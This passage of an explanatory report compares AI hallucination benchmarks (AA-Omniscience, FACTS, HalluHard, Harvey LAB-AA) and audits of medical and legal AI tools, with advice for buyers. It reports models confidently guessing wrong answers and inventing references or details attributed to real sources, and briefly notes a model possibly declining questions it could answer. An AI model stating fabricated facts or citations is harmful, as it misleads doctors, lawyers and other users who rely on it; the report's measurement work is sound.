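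That is a little over half of the in-domain gain, and it passes the held-out test, which joint training alone does not pass. However, the new data sets are fairly similar to the training sets. HotpotQA, like one of the training sets, asks questions that require combining several facts, and SelfAware, like another, asks questions with no definite answer. The circuit may therefore work across subjects but only for questions with no answer, not for those whose answer the model never learned.

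## Benchmarks by subject and audits of specialised products

The experiments so far mostly changed one part of a system and kept the rest fixed. Finished products differ in many ways, including the underlying model, its age, the documents it can search, its hidden instructions and the length of its answers. Comparing them can help a buyer choose, but it rarely shows why one did better. Suppose a company's medical training adds 6 points of accuracy to a model, while a newer general model is 10 points better than the one the company started from. The medical product will score 4 points below the newer model even though the training worked. Buskila avoided this problem by comparing a general model with a medical version of the same model, but a buyer usually can't do that with a commercial product.

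### AA-Omniscience

Jackson and colleagues built AA-Omniscience for Artificial Analysis, a company that benchmarks AI models. The original version had 6,000 questions on 42 topics in six domains: business, health, law, software engineering, humanities and social sciences, and science, engineering and mathematics. A program based on GPT-5 wrote the questions from authoritative sources and rewrote or dropped the ambiguous ones. For example, "Which case addressed remoteness of damage in contract law?" has many right answers, so the program rewrote it as a question about a Privy Council case decided in 2020.

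Models answer from memory, with no search or documents. The prompt tells them that admitting ignorance is better than giving a wrong answer, and a second model grades each reply as right, partly right, wrong or not attempted. The Omniscience Index is the number of right answers minus wrong ones per hundred questions, so it ranges from −100 to 100. A model that declined every question would score 0, which would have put it fourth out of 36 models in November 2025. Jackson and colleagues acknowledge this weakness, but even the most cautious model attempted 42% of the questions.

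The table gives some of the November 2025 results as a baseline, followed by later ones. Artificial Analysis publishes only some of these figures for each model, but the rest can be calculated from the definitions. For example, GPT-5.5 got 57% right and had an index of 20, so it got 37% wrong, which is 86% of the 43% it did not get right.

| | Right | Wrong | Hallucination rate | Index |
|---|---|---|---|---|
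| *Original questions, November 2025* | | | | |
| Claude 4.1 Opus | 36% | 31% | 48% | 5 |
| Grok 4 | 39% | 39% | 64% | about 0 |
| GPT-5 | 39% | 49% | 81% | −10 |
| *Original questions, 2026* | | | | |
| GPT-5.5 | 57% | 37% | 86% | 20 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 67% | 24% | 73% | 43 |
| *Revised questions, from October 2026* | | | | |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 68% | 22% | 69% | 46 |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 59% | 5% | 11% | 54 |

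Grok 4 and GPT-5 answered the same number of questions correctly in November 2025, but when they lacked the answer, GPT-5 guessed wrongly far more often. By the time Jackson and colleagues tested GPT-5.5, OpenAI's best accuracy had risen by 18 points, but its hallucination rate had not fallen. There were fewer questions that GPT-5.5 couldn't answer correctly, so it had fewer to guess at, like the fine-tuned medical model in the earlier example of 100 questions.

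Artificial Analysis revised the test in October 2026. According to its *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology*, the new version has 3,000 questions. The company removed questions that most models could answer and the 600 it had made public, corrected others and added new ones, so scores on the two versions are not comparable. Gemini 4 Carbon leads the current standings, *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, with an index of 54, ahead of Claude Opus 5.5 with 48 and Claude Fable 5.1 with 46.

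Gemini 4 Carbon leads because it rarely guesses. Claude Fable 5.1 gives about 9 more right answers per hundred questions, but also about 17 more wrong ones. If a right answer earns 1 point, Gemini 4 Carbon scores higher whenever the penalty for a wrong answer is more than about 0.54 points.

A low hallucination rate alone can be misleading. Shortly before the revision, the lowest rate Jackson and colleagues listed was 1%, for MiniCPM5-1B, a model with about a billion parameters. A model that small has learned few of the answers to expert questions, so it must have declined to answer nearly all the questions.

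### Whether a model guesses equally in every subject

If a model's tendency to guess is general, its hallucination rate should vary less between subjects than its accuracy does. AA-Omniscience would be a good test of this, but Artificial Analysis publishes the results by domain only as a chart coloured from the worst model in each domain to the best, without accuracy or hallucination rates.

In the November 2025 domain rankings, Claude 4.1 Opus led in law, software engineering and the humanities, GPT-5.1 led in business, and Grok 4 led in both health and science. Jackson and colleagues conclude that buyers should choose a model for their own subject instead of taking the overall leader. That is sensible advice, but the rankings don't show whether a model leads a domain because it answers more questions correctly or because it guesses less often. A model with 36% accuracy and a 50% hallucination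 rate has an index of 4, while a model with an 80% hallucination rate needs about 47% accuracy to match it.

Accuracy is also hard to compare between domains because the question writers tested each question on models from several laboratories and kept a set that was hard enough. If models score lower in law than in health, the law questions may just be harder.

The overall figures imply that Gemini 4 Argon limits its guessing in most of the six domains. It had the lowest hallucination rate on the revised questions, 4%. If one domain supplied a sixth of the questions it did not get right, its rate there could be at most 24%, even if it made no wrong guesses in the others. In November 2025 the rate for Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro had been more than three times Claude 4.5 Haiku's 26%, so Google seems to have reduced guessing in many subjects at once. Argon's index was no higher than 46, which means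 it got at most about 48% of the questions right, and it may have been too cautious, declining some that it could have answered.

*How LLMs Cite and Why It Matters* (2026) reports figures by subject, though for a different task. It checked the references that models gave when asked to help with academic writing. The models had made up 26.6% of the references in language processing and AI, 39.4% in biomedicine, 41.8% in climate and environmental science, and 50.1% in structural engineering. The paper attributes this order to training data, since AI researchers publish most of their work openly online and structural engineers publish mainly in subscription journals.

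These percentages count all references, including those the models knew, so the large differences between subjects may reflect how much the models know rather than how readily they guess. Suppose models lack a suitable reference 30% of the time in AI and 56% in structural engineering, and make one up in 90% of those cases. They would then invent 27% and 50% of their references, close to the real figures, while guessing at the same rate in both subjects. Separating ignorance from guessing would also require counting how often a model said it had no reference to offer.

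### Recall, search and supplied documents

Google's FACTS suite compares kinds of task instead of subjects. Cheng, Jacovi and colleagues (2025), in *The FACTS Leaderboard*, tested 15 models on four sets of tasks, one of which involves images. The other three are:

- **Recall:** 2,104 short questions that models answer from memory. Wikipedia contains every answer, but five open models all failed on each question.
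- **Search:** 1,884 questions that usually require combining several facts. Every model uses the same search engine.
- **Grounding:** requests for a long answer based only on a supplied document, such as a summary of a medical study. An answer counts as accurate if the document supports everything in it and it deals with the request.

The table shows seven of the models. The hallucination rates are calculated from the shares of questions that each model got right and declined.

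| | Recall, right | Recall, hallucination rate | Search, right | Search, hallucination rate | Grounding |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 76% | 94% | 84% | 73% | 69% |
| o3 | 57% | 96% | 75% | 71% | 36% |
| GPT-5 | 56% | 70% | 78% | 59% | 70% |
| Claude 4.1 Opus | 33% | 55% | 65% | 23% | 55% |
| Claude 4.5 Opus | 31% | 80% | 73% | 37% | 62% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 31% | 93% | 60% | 46% | 70% |
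| GPT-5 mini | 16% | 20% | 68% | 30% | 58% |

The accuracy scores are only loosely correlated. Across all 15 models, the correlation is about 0.50 between recall and search, 0.33 between recall and grounding, and 0.18 between search and grounding. The correlation between recall and search falls to about 0.27 without Gemini 3 Pro, which came first in both. OpenAI's o3 recalled nearly twice as many facts as Gemini 2.5 Flash but was about half as likely to keep to a supplied document.

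Noise in the grounding scores may hide part of the relationship. Cheng and colleagues used language models to judge whether a document supported an answer. On a test set of 320 human-labelled answers, most of the candidate judges agreed with the label only 70–80% of the time.

Hallucination rates were more consistent. The correlation between models' rates on recall and with search is about 0.70, and leaving out either Gemini 3 Pro or the unusually cautious GPT-5 mini barely changes it. Nearly every model guessed less when it could search, but those that guessed most from memory also tended to guess most with search. This fits the idea that readiness to guess is more a property of the model than accuracy is. With only 15 models, though, 0.70 is not reliably different from 0.50, and several of the models come from the same developer, which probably trained them in similar ways.

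The ranking also changes from one test to another. Grok 4 had a lower hallucination rate than GPT-5 on AA-Omniscience (64% against 81%) but a higher one on the FACTS recall questions (81% against 70%). Both benchmarks test recall of short facts, so the reversal probably comes from differences in the prompts, questions or model settings. A buyer who wants a cautious model should therefore measure caution with the finished system's prompt.

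### Clinical tools against general models

OpenEvidence and UpToDate Expert AI answer doctors' questions by searching medical literature and reference articles. *General-Purpose Large Language Models Outperform Specialized Clinical AI Tools on Medical Benchmarks* (Vishwanath et al., 2026) compared them with GPT-5.2, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6. The paper appeared in *Nature Medicine*, which also published the reviewers' reports and the replies to them.

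Two of the comparison's three parts were automated tests. One used 500 exam questions from MedQA. The other used 500 items from HealthBench, an OpenAI benchmark in which a model replies to a conversation about health and a grader checks the reply against criteria that doctors wrote. General models did better than the clinical tools on these tests.

In the third and most informative part, Vishwanath and colleagues took 100 questions that clinicians at NYU Langone, a hospital system in New York, had typed into an internal GPT chatbot during ordinary work. Twelve doctors rated the answers without knowing which system had written them. They scored each answer from 1 to 4 for correctness, completeness, safety and clarity, and could also flag it as harmful or hallucinated. Each answer received three ratings, for a total of 1,800. The study also added Google's AI Overview, the summary that appears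 above ordinary search results, to the systems being compared.

| | Average rating (1–4) |
|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 3.62 |
| GPT-5.2 | 3.54 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 3.52 |
| Google AI Overview | 3.27 |
| OpenEvidence | 3.24 |
| UpToDate Expert AI | 3.17 |

All the statistically significant differences were between the top three and the bottom three. Every one of the 12 doctors rated the general models above the clinical tools. Their rankings of the six systems had an agreement score of 0.65, where 1 means that all the rankings are identical. (This measures whether doctors agreed about the systems, which is easier than agreeing about a particular answer.)

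The gap is about 0.35 points on a scale with a range of 3, and it is weak evidence about hallucination. The doctors did not flag any system significantly more often than the others for harmful content or hallucination. The study used 100 questions, so it could have missed a modest difference, but it provides no evidence that the clinical tools stated more falsehoods.

OpenEvidence trailed Claude Opus 4.6 by 0.28 overall, partly because it averaged only 2.84 for clarity. If the overall rating is a plain average of the four scores, its other three averaged about 3.37, and matching that in clarity would have narrowed the gap to about 0.15.

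The clinical tools' lower ratings are harder to attribute to specialisation because Google's AI Overview, which is not a medical product, received a similar rating. All three lower-rated systems base their answers on searches and have to serve many users quickly, so they may use smaller models or write shorter answers. Those differences could explain the lower ratings even if medical specialisation helps.

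### The dispute over the medical comparison

One reviewer thought the first version's flaws were too serious to fix through ordinary revision. That version used only GPT-4.1 to grade HealthBench, so OpenAI had made the benchmark, the grader and one of the leading systems. The reviewer argued that this would favour OpenAI's style, especially on subjective criteria such as communication.

Vishwanath and colleagues responded by adding the doctors' ratings and replacing GPT-4.1 as the judge with a majority vote of GPT-5.2, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6. The reviewer called this a reasonable fix but pointed out that the new judges were also among the models being tested, and wanted readers to treat the doctors' ratings as the main evidence and HealthBench as a supplement. That seems right, because the doctors' ratings do not depend on any developer's grader. They also produced the same two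 groups as the automated tests.

The reviewer also objected to how the study put questions to the systems. It used the clinical tools' websites but reached the general models through programming interfaces, and a website may add hidden instructions or cut answers short. Vishwanath and colleagues replied that the clinical tools offer no programming interface. The reviewer accepted this constraint but noted that it still affects the results, and suggested matching the length or format of the answers. The websites' limits are a serious confound for a researcher asking whether specialisation works, but they are part of the product for a doctor choosing between the tools as sold.

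Another worry was that general models might have seen MedQA and HealthBench in training, since both are public. The 100 clinical questions came from private conversations, which largely removes that problem. But they may introduce a different bias, because clinicians had chosen to put them to a GPT chatbot. Clinicians may look up other things, such as an exact dose, in a reference work like UpToDate, and questions collected from its users might favour it.

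A second reviewer pointed to another benchmark, NOHARM, where a specialised medical system narrowly beat the best general model. The reviewer also suggested that general models may be ahead partly because their developers update them more often. If the general models' progress slows, the benefit of medical tuning might become visible. The general models tested did change during the review, from GPT-5, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.5 in the first version to their successors in the published one.

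Even the revised study left out cost, speed and the quality of citations. Citation quality matters for these products because a doctor may use a reference tool mainly to find and check the source of a recommendation. The *Peer Review File* therefore supports a narrower conclusion than the paper's title: on these questions, doctors preferred answers from the newest general models to those from two clinical products.

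### Legal research tools

Some companies have sold legal research tools as free of hallucination because the tools search a legal database before they answer. In *Hallucination-Free?* (2025), Magesh, Surani and colleagues tested three such tools, Lexis+ AI, Westlaw AI-Assisted Research and Ask Practical Law AI, on about 200 questions. They counted an answer as a hallucination if it was wrong or if it cited a source that did not support it. The tools hallucinated on 17% to 33% of the questions. GPT-4, which had no legal database to search, hallucinated more often.

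The tests date from 2024, so the figures do not describe today's legal tools or general models. The tests disproved the companies' advertising claims and supported the view that a legal product was then safer than a chatbot without a legal database. They could not show which part of the product made it safer. Giving GPT-4 the same database would have been a fairer test of whether the companies' own work added anything beyond search.

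Fan, Delsad and colleagues (2026), in *HalluHard*, reused many of the same legal questions to test newer general models. They added questions about research papers, medical guidelines and programming, for a total of 950 opening questions. A second model then generated follow-up questions based on each conversation. In every subject except programming, models had to cite a source for each factual claim. A program then searched the web, opened the cited documents and checked whether each source existed and whether it supported the claim.

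Claude Opus 4.5 with web search was the best system, hallucinating about 30% of the time on average across the four subjects. Without search, the same model hallucinated about 60% of the time. Even with search, it often cited a suitable source and then invented a detail. In one case it cited a real paper about a set of test questions and described the questions as time-sensitive, although the paper requires that their answers not change over time. Checking only that a source exists would not catch this error.

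These numbers aren't directly comparable, so they don't show that general models with search now match the legal tools of 2024. *Hallucination-Free?* counted whole answers, while Fan and colleagues mostly counted single claims. If 5% of claims are false and an answer contains ten independent claims, about 40% of answers contain at least one error. A rate of 30% per claim is therefore much worse than 30% per answer. The follow-up questions also made the newer test harder, because errors in early replies tended to carry over into later ones.

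The checking program agreed with two human annotators 88% of the time on whether a source supported a claim, while the annotators agreed with each other 92.5% of the time. Fan and colleagues made this comparison on about 120 claims, all from the research questions, so the program's accuracy on legal claims is less certain.

Harvey LAB-AA, a more recent benchmark, tests legal work instead of legal questions. Artificial Analysis runs it using 120 private tasks in 24 areas of practice, written by Harvey, a company that sells AI to law firms. A model reads the documents in a case and writes a memo, a marked-up contract or something similar. Three other models grade the result against a list of 44 to 90 requirements. Since the latest revision, a single serious hallucination reduces the score for a task to zero. Harvey had found that hallucinations were among the main reasons legal experts preferred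 one piece of work to another when both were otherwise complete.

In this test, graders count as hallucinations only statements that contradict the case documents, quotations that the documents do not contain, and claims about the case that have no basis in them. They do not check citations to statutes or past cases, so a model could invent a precedent, the best-known failure of AI in law, and lose no points under the hallucination rule. The test is therefore closer to FACTS grounding than to the audit of research tools, and a law firm would need to check legal citations separately. Results for a single area of practice are also very coarse, because each area has only five tasks.

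The two newer benchmarks show what current models can do with web search or a file of documents. This is useful to someone building a legal product, but it doesn't replace an audit of one, because neither benchmark tests a commercial research tool.

### Buying or building a specialised system

The specialised products did better than the general model in the legal audit and worse than the general models in the medical one. Neither study measures the effect of specialisation alone, because the strength of the underlying model also varied. The legal audit compared tools that could search with an older model that could not, while the medical study compared websites with the newest general models.

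General models have been improving fast enough to reverse such comparisons. On the original AA-Omniscience questions, the best index score rose from 5 to 44 in under a year. That test measures memory, which matters less for a product that searches a good collection, so its users may notice a smaller change. Still, a model adapted in 2025 could easily perform worse than a general model released a year later.

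A team building a system can separate the two influences by running an older and a newer model on its own questions, each with and without its collection of documents. If the documents help both models, the collection is worth keeping whichever model is best. If they help only the older one, the newer model may already know the material. The same design works for fine-tuning but takes more work, because the team has to repeat the training for each model. That is also a reason to put specialist knowledge in a searchable collection where possible, since a team can move the collection to a better model without retraining.

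The choice of underlying model should depend on the system's task. A tool that answers from supplied documents needs a model that keeps to them, and the FACTS results suggest that a test of memory is a poor guide to how well a model does this. A team that picked o3 over Gemini 2.5 Flash because o3 recalled more facts would have chosen the weaker model for answering from documents.

Someone buying a finished product has fewer options, but can ask the vendor which model it uses and when it last changed. The buyer can also put the same questions to the product and to a current general model with web search, and have experts judge the answers without knowing which system wrote them. A test of 100 questions is too small to separate two similar products, because a product that gets 20 wrong could plausibly have a true error rate anywhere from 13% to 29%.

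The experts should record wrong answers and refusals separately, and open the cited sources. An average quality rating like the one in the medical study combines clarity and completeness with correctness, so a well-written answer can score higher than a more reliable one. When a vendor advertises a hallucination rate, the buyer needs to know whether it is a share of answers or of claims, and whether citing a real source that does not support the claim counts as an error.
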